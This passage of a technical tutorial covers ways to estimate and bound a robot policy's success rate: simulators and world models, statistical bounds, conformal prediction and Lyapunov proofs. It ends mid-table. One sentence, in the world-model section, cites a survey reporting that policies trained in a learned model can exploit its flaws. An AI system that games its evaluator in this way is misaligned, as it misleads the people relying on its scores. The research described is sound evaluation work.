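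In the other example, a sign at the start of a corridor tells the agent whether to go left or right. An agent that remembered only the sign also acted optimally from much further away. One that used its full history soon did no better than chance, because the longer histories had never occurred in training. Remembering only the sign would not have helped if the agent had seen only one of the two signs in training.

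In both examples, Mustakim and Lehnert chose the abstraction themselves, and they leave learning one to future work. Their broader claim that fewer groups improve generalisation relies on the assumption that the share of time spent in each group is drawn at random, separately for training and testing, which may not be true of real tasks.

An evaluator can check whether the states in a group behave alike in the existing data, but the result is weak evidence about new states. A grouping that gives all corridor cells the same chance of success would pass every such check on cells 1 to 6, though it is wrong about cell 7. To find the mistake, the evaluator needs either knowledge of the floor or rollouts from cell 7. If the true success rate there is 0.5, seven rollouts have a 99% chance of including at least one failure.

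## Can a simulator or learned model replace missing experience?

A simulator can easily start a run in any state, so it seems to solve the problem when nobody can start the real robot in cell 7.

However, simulated runs follow the simulator's transition probabilities, which may differ from the real ones. Suppose an engineer builds a corridor simulator from data on cells 1 to 6 and gives all ten cells the same floor. Every simulated run from cell 7 then succeeds, although half of the real runs fail. The simulator contains only the real data and the engineer's assumptions, so the limit on extrapolating from covered states still applies. The simulator helps if those assumptions are correct in the new states, as when the equation for gravity's torque on a pendulum holds at angles that nobody has tested.

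### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma* relates the error in a policy's estimated value to the errors in the model's individual steps. Let $P$ be the true transition probabilities and $\hat P$ the model's, and assume that the model has the right rewards. The policy's value is $V$ in reality and $\hat V$ in the model. Both obey the Bellman equation, so we can subtract one equation from the other and rearrange:

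$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\delta(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(V(s') - \hat V(s')\big)\Big]$$

$$\delta(s,a) = \sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a) - \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,\hat V(s')$$

Here $\delta$ is the error from a single step. The remaining term is the value error in the next state, so we can apply the same equation to it, and so on. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proceeds this way and arrives at a sum over real runs of the policy from $s$:

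$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t+1}\,\delta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

If the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the error in the estimated value is at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. When $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 99 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it gives almost no information.

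A success probability can't exceed 1, so its error grows more slowly. For runs of at most $H$ steps, the lemma bounds the error by $H\varepsilon$. We can get a tighter bound by pairing a real run with a simulated run that starts in the same state and has the same random outcomes whenever possible. The two runs diverge with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and their results can differ only if they have diverged. The error is therefore at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$. The error equals this bound if the real robot has a fatal accident with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step and the simulated robot never does.

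| Steps in the run | Largest error if $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | Largest error if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 points | 9.6 points |
| 50 | 4.9 points | 39.5 points |
| 100 | 9.5 points | 63.4 points |
| 500 | 39.4 points | 99.3 points |

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves a bound on the error in discounted values that grows less than proportionally with the model error $\varepsilon$. No further analysis can improve this bound, so the remaining ways to reduce the error are to use a better model or simulate fewer steps.

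The entry-point formula sometimes lets an evaluator simulate fewer steps. The evaluator can simulate a run from a new state only until the run enters a region with good real data, then use the success rate estimated from those data. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, if a run takes 100 steps but reaches that region after 10, the maximum error from the simulator falls from 63.4 points to 9.6.

The lemma also shows where the model has to be accurate, because it weights each $\delta$ by how often real runs of the policy encounter it. In the simulator with ten identical floors, the only error is at cell 7, where $\delta = 0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. Every real run from cell 10 crosses cell 7 once, so the simulated success rate for cell 10 is 0.5 too high. Runs from cell 6 never visit cell 7, so the simulated rate for cell 6 is correct.

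The model's average error on its training data may therefore be a useless guide. In this example that error is zero, because the data come from cells 1 to 6. A second version of the lemma in the 2022 survey uses the average error on the data but adds a term for the difference between the evaluated policy and the policy that collected the data. To measure the errors that matter for cell 10, the evaluator would need real runs from cell 10, which the simulator was meant to replace.

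### Rankings and success rates

A simulator can be useful even if its success rates are wrong. Suppose it halves every success rate, so that three policies with real rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 get simulated rates of 0.45, 0.4 and 0.3. An engineer can still use it to pick the best policy. It can also rank conditions for one policy, such as whether a rug causes more failures than a dim light, which helps the engineer decide where to collect more training data.

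Deciding whether to use a policy in a particular state usually requires the actual success rate. If the fallback is a human who succeeds 70% of the time, the first two policies are better and the third is worse, but an engineer who compared their simulated rates with 70% would reject all three. A correct ranking of states has the same limitation, because the engineer can use it to decide which states to accept first but not where to stop.

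If the fallback is another policy, a simulator is accurate enough to choose between the two when it ranks them correctly in that state. A simulator that ranks them correctly on average may still rank them wrongly there, because it can underestimate one policy's performance much more than the other's.

Robotics studies usually report two measures of agreement. Pearson's correlation, $r$, is 1 if the real and simulated rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), introduced by Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, measures ranking errors. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all the policies. If the simulator swaps two policies with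 real rates of 0.70 and 0.65 and ranks a third correctly, the MMRV is $(0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3 \approx 0.033$. In the halving example, $r$ is 1 and the MMRV is 0, so neither measure detects that the simulator halves every rate.

### Tests with physics simulators and edited images

Li and colleagues ran policies trained on real robot data in a physics simulator called SIMPLER to predict their relative performance, not their exact success rates. To make the simulated arm move like the real one, they replayed recorded actions and adjusted the stiffness and damping of its joints. They also put photographs of the real room behind the simulated scene and copied real colours and textures onto the robot and the objects.

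Each policy's real tests on one of the two robots included 75 attempts to pick up a can, 60 to move one object near another and 54 to open or close drawers. Across six policies and these three tasks, SIMPLER's results had an average correlation of 0.924 with the real results and an average MMRV of 0.056. The usual substitute, which measures how closely a policy's actions match recorded human demonstrations, had a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

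The success rates were less accurate and depended heavily on appearance. In the drawer tasks, the gap between real and simulated success rates was 0.272 without visual matching and 0.136 with full matching. Matching the drawer and the robot but not the background gave a gap of 0.328, which was larger than with no matching, perhaps because the parts of the scene no longer looked consistent. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded in the can task with the simulator's original arm colours but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the adjusted versions.

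That sensitivity also appeared on the real robot. When Li and colleagues wrapped its arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance dropped more than another policy's, as the simulator had predicted. SIMPLER also predicted some changes in success quite accurately. The success of two policies fell by an average of 4% in reality and 2% in simulation with new plain table colours, and by 25% in reality and 24% in simulation with patterned tables.

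In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) predict failures without simulating any runs. They take camera images from the beginning of normal runs and edit them with an image generator, for example by changing the lighting or adding a person beside the table. They then measure how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image is from its representations of normal images. They count an image as an anomaly if this distance exceeds a cutoff, set so that the share of anomalies among normal images matches the policy's normal failure rate of about 35%. The predicted failure rate is the share of edited images that count as anomalies.

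They tested the predictions for two grasping policies in 12 changed conditions, with at least 20 real trials per policy and condition, and more than 500 in total. The results were hard to guess in advance. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres reduced one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. For the first policy, the rank correlation between predicted and real success was 0.8 and the average absolute error was 0.10. For the second, they were 0.7 and 0.19. With 20 trials and a true success rate of 0.5, chance alone makes the measured rate wrong by about 0.09 on average. Chance may therefore explain most of the error for the first policy, but it probably doesn't explain all of the error for the second.

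This is a novelty detector that uses the policy's own representation of the images and sets its cutoff from the policy's known failure rate. The tests compare average rates for whole conditions, so they don't show whether the policy fails when it starts from the images the detector flags. The method also can't detect changes that are invisible in the first image, such as a heavier object. Its ranking of conditions was still useful for choosing where to collect data. About 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance raised success there by a factor of two to seven.

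### Learned world models

A *world model* is a learned simulator, often a video generator that predicts what a robot's cameras will see after each action. The policy chooses an action based on the generated images, the model generates the images that follow, and the loop repeats. Developers don't have to build every object and room by hand, but both the images and the physics come from training data.

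In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras. The team compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. Human judges watched the generated videos, each showing eight seconds of robot time, and scored them as successes or failures. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the policies well, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones.

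The team then edited the scenes to include a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle, and recreated them in reality to check the predictions. For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the model correctly predicted that soft toys would hurt performance least and unfamiliar objects most. The correlation across conditions was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06, but the predicted success rates were again too low. With only four conditions, the correlation is weak evidence on its own, because four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time.

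The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana. In a scene with scissors on an open laptop, it closed the laptop without removing them, and the team reproduced this with real props. A simulator doesn't need accurate success rates to find such failures, as long as someone can check them afterwards. But some generated failures may not be real. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

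Other world models make tasks too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares two world models with reality on three policies and three tasks, using five real runs and 11 simulated ones for each combination. Both models tended to overestimate how well the policies did. So an engineer can't assume that a world model's success rate is a cautious estimate, or correct it by adding a standard amount.

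World models can also rank policies in the wrong order. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tests three policies on 17 tasks in several world models. Some of these models had learned to compress images only by reconstructing them. When they generated videos with just two sampling steps, they ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on the real robot. Models that had also learned how images change over time kept the correct order.

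A realistic video can still show the wrong outcome. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, studied seven video world models on eight kinds of task. Their benchmark contains 2,989 recorded real trajectories, about half from human operators and half from policies. They also collected 324,000 short simulated segments and joined them into complete runs of 20 to 30 segments. Human judges scored each run from 0 to 3, and a crude video with the right outcome scored higher than a convincing video with the wrong one. In this study, the best evaluators were the models that kept following the robot's actions over long runs, not those with the most realistic short clips. This fits the simulation lemma, because small errors in the response to actions accumulate even if every frame looks good.

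A model whose results match reality for existing policies may not do so for policies trained or selected in it. According to the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), policies trained in a model can learn to exploit its flaws instead of acquiring skills that work in reality. Even if the policies are fixed, choosing the one with the highest simulated score from hundreds can favour those that benefit from the model's mistakes.

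### Correcting the simulator with real trials

A small number of real trials can correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run the policy in $n$ situations both in reality and in simulation. Let $Y_i$ be the real score in situation $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one. They also simulate $N$ further situations, with scores $f'_j$. The corrected estimate of the real average is

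$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the simulated average, and the second estimates how far the simulator is off. In one experiment, the average simulated score was 0.174 over 700 objects. For 60 objects tested both ways, the average was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation. The simulated scores for these objects were 0.058 too low on average, so the corrected estimate is $0.174 + 0.058 = 0.232$.

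If both sets of situations are random samples of those we care about, this estimate is right on average, however bad the simulator is. The quality of the simulator affects only the typical error, which is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{Y-f}$ is the variance of the differences between paired scores and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the simulated scores. More simulation shrinks the second term but not the first. With real trials alone, the typical error is $\sqrt{\sigma^2_Y/n}$, so the simulator can help only if the differences vary less than the real scores do.

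In the experiment with the 60 objects, Badithela and colleagues tested a policy that had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate. They ran it on about 120 real objects, most of them toy kitchen items, with five starting positions for each. Scores ranged from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, and each object's real score was the average of its five runs. They repeatedly drew 60 of the objects at random to see how the method would do with fewer real trials. They also tested $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot policy, after further training on seven objects. As a check, they treated one version of a simulator as reality and another, with different lighting, as the simulation. The table shows typical errors calculated from the variances in their results. The last row uses 100 paired tests, and the others use 60.

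| Test | Correlation of paired scores | Typical error, real trials only | Typical error with unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.042 | 0.030 |
| $\pi_0$, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| $\pi_0$, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| One simulator treated as reality | 0.97 | 0.034 | 0.008 |

The correction reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by just over 25% for the tomato policy and just over 20% for $\pi_0$ with four starting positions. With only the three easier positions, it made the $\pi_0$ estimate less precise. The simulated average for those positions was quite close to the real one (0.932 versus 0.983), but the simulator gave no useful information about which cases would fail.

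### Where the real trials take place

The correction assumes that the evaluator picks the real trials at random from all the situations of interest. Suppose the engineer with the ten-floor simulator wants the average success rate over starts from all ten cells of the corridor. The true average is 0.8, because the rate is 1 from cells 1 to 6 and 0.5 from the other four. If all the real trials start in cells 1 to 6, the simulator's predictions match every result, so the correction is 0 and the estimate stays at 1. If the trials start in cells picked at random from all ten, the correction is −0.2 on average, which brings the average estimate to 0.8.

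The evaluator can test some cells more often than others if the analysis gives less weight to trials from the cells tested more often. This reweighting requires every cell to have some chance of a real trial, so it cannot cover states that are too dangerous to test.

Badithela and colleagues met this assumption only approximately. Their additional simulated objects came from a digital library, not from the same collection as the real ones. For $\pi_0$ with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the real collection and 0.772 on the library, which suggests that the library's objects were harder. The corrected estimate was 0.777, while the average real score was 0.825. If the real collection represents the objects that the robot will meet, the correction made the estimate about five points worse.

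Even with properly random trials, the method corrects only the average, not the estimate for each state. Subtracting 0.2 from every simulated rate in the corridor gives 0.8 for all ten cells, although none has a true rate of 0.8. The engineer would then wrongly reject cells 1 to 6 at a threshold of 0.9, and wrongly accept cells 7 to 10 at a threshold of 0.75.

Correcting the two groups of cells separately, by 0 and −0.5, would give the right rate for every cell. This requires real trials in both groups and a reason to think the simulator's error is similar within each. It also leaves fewer trials for each correction. With 60 real trials split evenly among four groups, the typical error of each correction is about twice that of a single correction based on all 60.

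## How sure can one be that the estimate is right?

An estimated success rate of 0.9 could come from nine successes in ten runs or from 900 in 1,000, and the second is much stronger evidence. To decide whether a state belongs to the competence region, an evaluator needs a *lower bound*, a number that the true success rate is unlikely to fall below. Several methods can produce one, but each depends on an assumption that may be false in the new states.

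### Counting failures

If the true success rate from a state is below 0.9, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is less than $0.9^n$. An evaluator who accepts the state only after $n$ runs without a failure, and wants at most a 5% risk of accepting a state that is not good enough, needs

$$0.9^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} \approx 28.4$$

So 29 clean runs show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 0.9. An evaluator who wants to allow one failure has to include its probability too:

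$$0.9^n + n \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

If one run fails, the evaluator needs 46 runs in total to show with 95% confidence that the policy succeeds at least 90% of the time. With only 29 runs, one failure lowers the bound on the success rate from 0.902 to 0.847. The Clopper–Pearson method gives this bound by finding the success rate at which there would be exactly a 5% chance of seeing no more failures than were observed.

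The test is strict. A state with a true success rate of 0.95 has only a 23% chance of completing 29 runs without a failure, and a state with a rate of 0.99 has a 75% chance.

The corridor has twelve cells, counting d1 and d2. If the evaluator tests each cell 29 times and accepts those with no failures, each bad cell has up to a 5% chance of being accepted, so the chance of accepting at least one bad cell could be much higher. By the *union bound*, this chance is at most the sum of the individual risks. Allowing each cell a risk of $0.05/12 \approx 0.0042$ therefore keeps the total to at most 5%. The smallest $n$ satisfying $0.9^n \le 0.05/12$ is 53, so the evaluator needs 53 runs per cell, or 636 in all.

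| Failures allowed | Runs for one state | Runs per state for twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 53 |
| 1 | 46 | 73 |
| 2 | 61 | 92 |

With 53 runs from each cell, the evaluator can accept the cells that pass even if others fail. To claim only that all twelve cells are good, 29 clean runs from each would be enough, because a bad cell would have to pass its own test for the evaluator to accept the claim wrongly. This shorter test doesn't help in this corridor, where four of the cells have a success rate of 0.5.

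Knowing the route can save far more runs. Every successful run from d1 passes through d2 and then cells 6 to 1, so the success rate from d1 can't be higher than the rate from any of those cells, and so 29 runs from d1 without a failure are enough to accept all eight cells.

The number of runs needed grows quickly as the true success rate gets close to the threshold. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many runs it takes to show a success rate of at least 95% with 90% confidence. It takes 45 runs if none fail and 77 if one fails, but 2,275 if 100 fail, which is an observed failure rate of 4.4%.

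Researchers tested policies in simulation under nine combinations of noise in the robot's observations and actions, with 10,000 runs for each. A run counted as a failure if the robot did not complete its task or exceeded a limit on unsafe behaviour. For one policy controlling a four-legged robot, seven of the nine combinations passed. One of the other two had an observed failure rate of 4.64%, below the 5% limit, but did not pass because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.14%. Applying the results to noise levels between those tested requires assuming that the failure rate changes gradually.

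### Stopping early and repeating conditions

These calculations assume that the evaluator fixes the number of runs and the allowed failures in advance. Suppose an evaluator plans 29 runs, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 46. A state with a success rate of just under 0.9 could then pass either with no failures in the first 29 runs (4.7%) or with one failure in the first 29 and none in the next 17 (2.5%). This raises the risk of wrongly accepting the state from 5% to 7.2%.

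A *confidence sequence* lets the evaluator check the results after every run. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) defines it as a series of ranges, updated with each new result, that with high probability all contain the true average. A test based on the same idea starts with a score of 1. Each success multiplies the score by $0.98/0.9$, and each failure multiplies it by $0.02/0.1$. If the true success rate is 0.9 or lower, the expected score never rises, so the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore accept the state as soon as the score reaches 20. This takes 36 clean runs, or 56 runs if one of them fails, compared with 29 and 46 for tests of fixed length.

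The runs also have to be independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. For example, suppose a robot always succeeds when its camera is calibrated correctly and always fails when it isn't, and the person who calibrates it each morning gets it wrong one day in four. The robot's true success rate is 75%, but 29 runs on a single day have a 75% chance of showing no failures. Doing one run on each of 29 days would avoid this.

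### Trials of learned robot policies

In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) applied such bounds to a robot that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. There were no other objects on the table during training. They ran the robot 50 times in each of two new settings, one with another red object in view and one where the added objects were all other colours.

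With objects of other colours, the robot succeeded 38 times, which gives a lower bound of 0.641 on its success rate at 95% confidence. With the other red object, it succeeded 4 times, for a lower bound of 0.035. A user who needs a 60% success rate could use the policy in the first setting but not in the second. Vincent and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. The same results can therefore give slightly different bounds.

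Vincent and colleagues also checked the method in simulation, where they could run enough trials to know the true success rates. They changed the colour of objects or backgrounds in five tasks and calculated 100 lower bounds for each task, each from 40 runs. Depending on the task, the bounds held 90% to 97% of the time, close to the intended 95%. The colour changes greatly reduced success in two tasks and did little harm in the other three, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They conclude that without assumptions about how the new setting differs, the policy has to run there before anyone can bound its performance.

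According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs. Many robotics papers use fewer. In *HAF-VLA* (2026), one method succeeded in three of ten runs on a task, which gives a 95% interval of 11% to 60% for its success rate.

Recent methods somewhat reduce the number of trials needed. Badithela and colleagues, whose corrected simulator appeared in the previous section, used 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations to narrow the width of a 90% interval for a policy's average score from 0.187 to 0.16. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares policies with a test that can stop early and counts partial progress as well as success, and reports needing up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-length tests. Partial progress can show that one policy is better than another without showing that either succeeds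 90% of the time.

### What a bound on an average covers

So far, each bound has been for a single starting state or setting. An evaluator can also draw a new starting state at random for each run. If 29 such runs all succeed, the *average* success rate over the starting states is at least 0.9 with 95% confidence. But a policy could average 0.9 and still always fail from one state that accounts for a tenth of all starts.

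In *HWAM* (2026), a humanoid robot that had learned to pick up sweets succeeded in 84 of 119 trials, or 70.6%, with a 95% interval of 61.9% to 78.0%. When the results were split into five regions of the workspace, the success rate ranged from 41.7% to 95.8%. The interval is for the average over all the trials, so the rates for individual regions can fall outside it, as these two do.

An evaluator needs many more runs to show that most starting states are good, for example that at least 90% of them have a success rate of at least 0.9. A state with a lower success rate passes a test of 29 runs without a failure at most 4.7% of the time. If more than 10% of states are this bad, a randomly chosen state passes with a probability of at most $1 - 0.1 \times 0.953 \approx 0.905$. Since $0.905^{30} \approx 0.05$, 30 random states would all pass at most about 5% of the time, so the evaluator needs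 29 clean runs from each of 30 random states, or 870 runs, for about 95% confidence. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound of this type for tasks instead of starting states. The bound limits the chance that the policy falls short on the next new task, if that task comes from the same distribution as those tested.

Bounds on averages may no longer hold if the starting states change. Let $f(s)$ be the failure rate from state $s$, $d_1(s)$ its share of the starts in the test, and $d_2(s)$ its share later. If no state's share has grown by more than a factor of $k$, then

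$$\sum_s d_2(s)\,f(s) \le k\sum_s d_1(s)\,f(s)$$

After 29 clean runs, the upper bound on the average failure rate is about 10%. If some states become up to three times as common, the bound rises to about 30%. If the robot starts in a state that had no chance of appearing in the test, $k$ is infinite and the test gives no bound.

### Picking the states that did best

If an evaluator keeps only the states with high estimates, those estimates will be too high on average. Suppose there are 100 states, each with a true success rate of 0.8. The evaluator runs the policy ten times from each and accepts the states with at least nine successes. About 38 states will pass by chance, and their average estimate will be 0.93, although each one's true rate is 0.8.

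The same thing happens when the true rates differ. For any one state, the estimate is right on average over all possible results. Keeping only the high results raises that average but not the true rate. Success predictors have this problem too, because the states with the highest predictions include many where the prediction was too high.

The evaluator can correct this error by running the policy again from the accepted states and averaging only the new results. That average will be close to 0.8. If each of 29 new runs starts from an accepted state chosen at random, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.15%. Combining the new results with the old ones would bring back part of the error.

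Selecting states first can also save runs. Five quick runs from each of the corridor's twelve cells would usually eliminate all four bad cells. The union bound for the second round then covers only the remaining eight, which need 49 clean runs each, or 392 in all. Including the 60 quick runs, the total is 452, compared with 636 without the first round.

Choosing among policies creates the same problem. *PACER* (2026) reports a test of eight versions of a policy for taking apart electronics, with 100 real trials each. The best version succeeded 74 times and the next best 72 times. If all eight had a true success rate of 70%, the highest score would average about 76, so a score of 74 is weak evidence that the winner's true rate is above 70%.

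### Bounds from another policy's data

If running the policy is too dangerous, a bound can sometimes come from runs of a different policy, weighted by importance sampling. But a few of the weighted rewards can be enormous, which makes ordinary bounds useless. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, gives

$$\mu \ge \bar X - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\mu$ is the true average, $\bar X$ the observed average of $n$ results, and $b$ the largest possible result (the smallest is 0).

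Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, solved this problem by capping the weighted rewards. They replace each result $X_i$ with $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$. Since capping can only lower the average, a lower bound for the capped results is also a lower bound for the original ones. If $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance of the capped results, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

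$$\mu \ge \bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

A low cap discards too much reward, and a high cap makes the last two terms large. Choosing the cap that gives the best bound on the same data would be another case of selection, so Thomas and colleagues choose the cap using a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound from the rest.

One test of the method used a simplified version of the problem in which a weak car has to reverse before it can climb a hill. The estimated performance from 100,000 recorded runs was 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method's 95% confidence lower bound was 0.154, while Hoeffding's inequality gave −5,831,000. The largest weighted reward in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was about $10^{9.4}$.

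The method still needs a lot of data. In a simulated advertising problem based on real website data, Thomas and colleagues needed two million recorded runs to show that a new policy got more clicks than the old one. The new policy's true average was about 0.086 clicks per run, and the old one's was about 0.0765.

The corridor gives a similar result. When the recorded walker steps left half the time and pauses half the time, it would typically take about 540,000 recorded runs to show that "step left" succeeds from cell 10 at least 40% of the time. Starting the policy itself in cell 10 would take about 75 runs. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that these methods need too much data for robotics, and that repeatedly resampling the recorded runs needs less data but gives only approximate bounds.

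The evaluator must also know how likely the recorded policy was to take each action. If rewards are at least 0, the lower bound holds even when the data lack some of the evaluated policy's actions, because missing actions can only lower the estimate. For example, if the recorded walker always took the detour around cell 7, the lower bound for crossing it is 0, which is correct but adds no information because rewards are already known to be at least 0.

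*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, extends this approach to choosing new policies. The user sets a minimum performance and an acceptable probability of returning a policy that falls below it, and the algorithm keeps the actual probability within that limit.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses past cases to set a cutoff that a new case will exceed with a known probability. For example, an evaluator could collect 99 runs that failed and record the success predictor's output for the starting state of each. The cutoff is the fifth-highest of these outputs, and the robot uses the policy only if the output for its own starting state is above the cutoff. If the next failing run comes from the same distribution as the 99, its output is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at most a 5% chance of being above the cutoff.

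The cutoff lets the robot start only 5% of the runs that would fail. This holds even if the predictor is poor, but a poor predictor will also reject most of the states from which the robot would succeed. The share of started runs that fail is a different number, and it depends on how many runs would fail without the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff also lets through 80% of the runs that would succeed. If half of all runs would fail, about 6% of the started runs fail. If the robot moves to a harder area where 90% of runs would fail, that share rises to 36%, even though the cutoff still stops 95% of the failures.

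The cutoff can also fail when conditions change. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) uses a related method to decide when a robot should decline to act, with a limit of 5% on safety violations when it does act. The median violation rate was between 2.7% and 4.4% in the original conditions and three kinds of changed conditions. It rose to 8.7% when the noise went beyond the range used to set the cutoff, and to 11.2% with still more noise. Individual cases can exceed the limit even where the median doesn't.

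Retraining the policy causes a similar shift, because the new policy visits different states. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) corrects for this by adding a margin to the cutoff. The correction requires a limit on how much the change of policy can alter a run's score.

### When several models disagree

Another common approach is to train several success predictors on the same data, for example with different random starting weights, and compare their outputs in a new state. If one predicts 0.9 and another 0.3, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.3 or more. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, and measuring it requires no extra runs of the policy.

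Agreement among predictors is much weaker evidence that the estimate is right. Five predictors trained on cells 1 to 6 of the corridor could all predict a success rate of 1 for cell 7 when the true rate is 0.5. Adding predictors doesn't help if they all learn from the same data and extrapolate in the same way.

The spread of the predictions is therefore not an error bound. An evaluator can still use the spread to decide where to run trials, or as the score in conformal prediction. Any guarantee then comes from the trials or the calibration data.

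### Proofs from a model of the dynamics

If we have equations for how the system moves, we may be able to prove that the policy works from every state in a set, including states that nobody has tested. Take a cart on a line, with its target at $x = 0$. It moves at a speed of

$$\dot x = x^3 + u$$

where $u$ is the control chosen by the policy. The designer ignored the cubic term, which is tiny near the target, and chose $u = -x$. At $x = 0.1$, the ignored term is only 1% as large as the control. We can take the design region to be all positions within 0.1 of the target.

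To find out how much further the policy works, we can use a *Lyapunov function*, which is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else. If the policy makes this function fall throughout a set that the cart cannot leave, the cart must approach the target. Let $V(x) = x^2$. Its rate of change is

$$\dot V = 2x\dot x = 2x(x^3 - x) = -2x^2(1-x^2)$$

This is negative whenever $0 < |x| < 1$, so the cart approaches the target from every starting position between −1 and 1, a range ten times as wide as the design region. Beyond that range, $V$ grows and the cart moves away from the target.

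We can also use $V$ to check whether the policy meets a time limit. When $|x| \le 0.9$, we have $\dot V \le -0.38V$, so $V$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-0.38t}$. Moving from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces $V$ by a factor of 81, so it takes at most $\ln 81/0.38 \approx 11.6$ seconds if $t$ is in seconds. Solving the equation exactly gives 3.0 seconds, so a policy can meet a time limit even when this bound is too loose to prove it.

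The proof depends on the equation. If the cubic term is really $1.5x^3$, the speed at $x = 0.9$ is $+0.19$, and the cart moves away from the target even though the proof covered that position. A designer who knows only that the coefficient is at most 1.5 can use this worst case instead:

$$\dot V \le -2x^2(1-1.5x^2)$$

This proves that the policy works for $|x| < 0.816$, a smaller range that allows for the uncertainty.

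*Reachability analysis* calculates every state the system could be in after a given number of steps. For example, suppose each step moves a cart from $x$ to $0.8x + w$, where the target is at 0 and the disturbance $w$ is between −0.1 and 0.1. If the cart starts within a distance $b$ of the target, it will be within $0.8b + 0.1$ after one step. Starting from $b = 1$, the limits are 0.9, 0.82, 0.756 and so on, down to 0.584 after eight steps, so every cart that starts within 1 of the target ends within 0.6 of it. If each disturbance has a 0.1% chance of falling outside this range, the result still holds with a probability of at least 99.2%.

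Such proofs are difficult for most learned policies. Vincent and colleagues note that formal methods usually place strict limits on the structure and complexity of both the policy and the model of its environment. For a policy that uses camera images, the model would have to describe how every state looks to the camera. GS and colleagues add that these methods don't work if a vendor reveals only the policy's actions, not its internals. A proof can still be useful for part of the state space. Fici and colleagues, for instance, proved that their controller works close to upright and used simulation at larger angles.

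### Comparing the methods

The table compares the methods using a success rate of 0.9 and 95% confidence where it gives numbers of runs.

| Method | What has to be true | Cost | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials from one state | Runs are independent and match the conditions of use | 29 clean runs | That state |
| Trials from each of twelve states | The same | 53 clean runs per state | Every state that passes |
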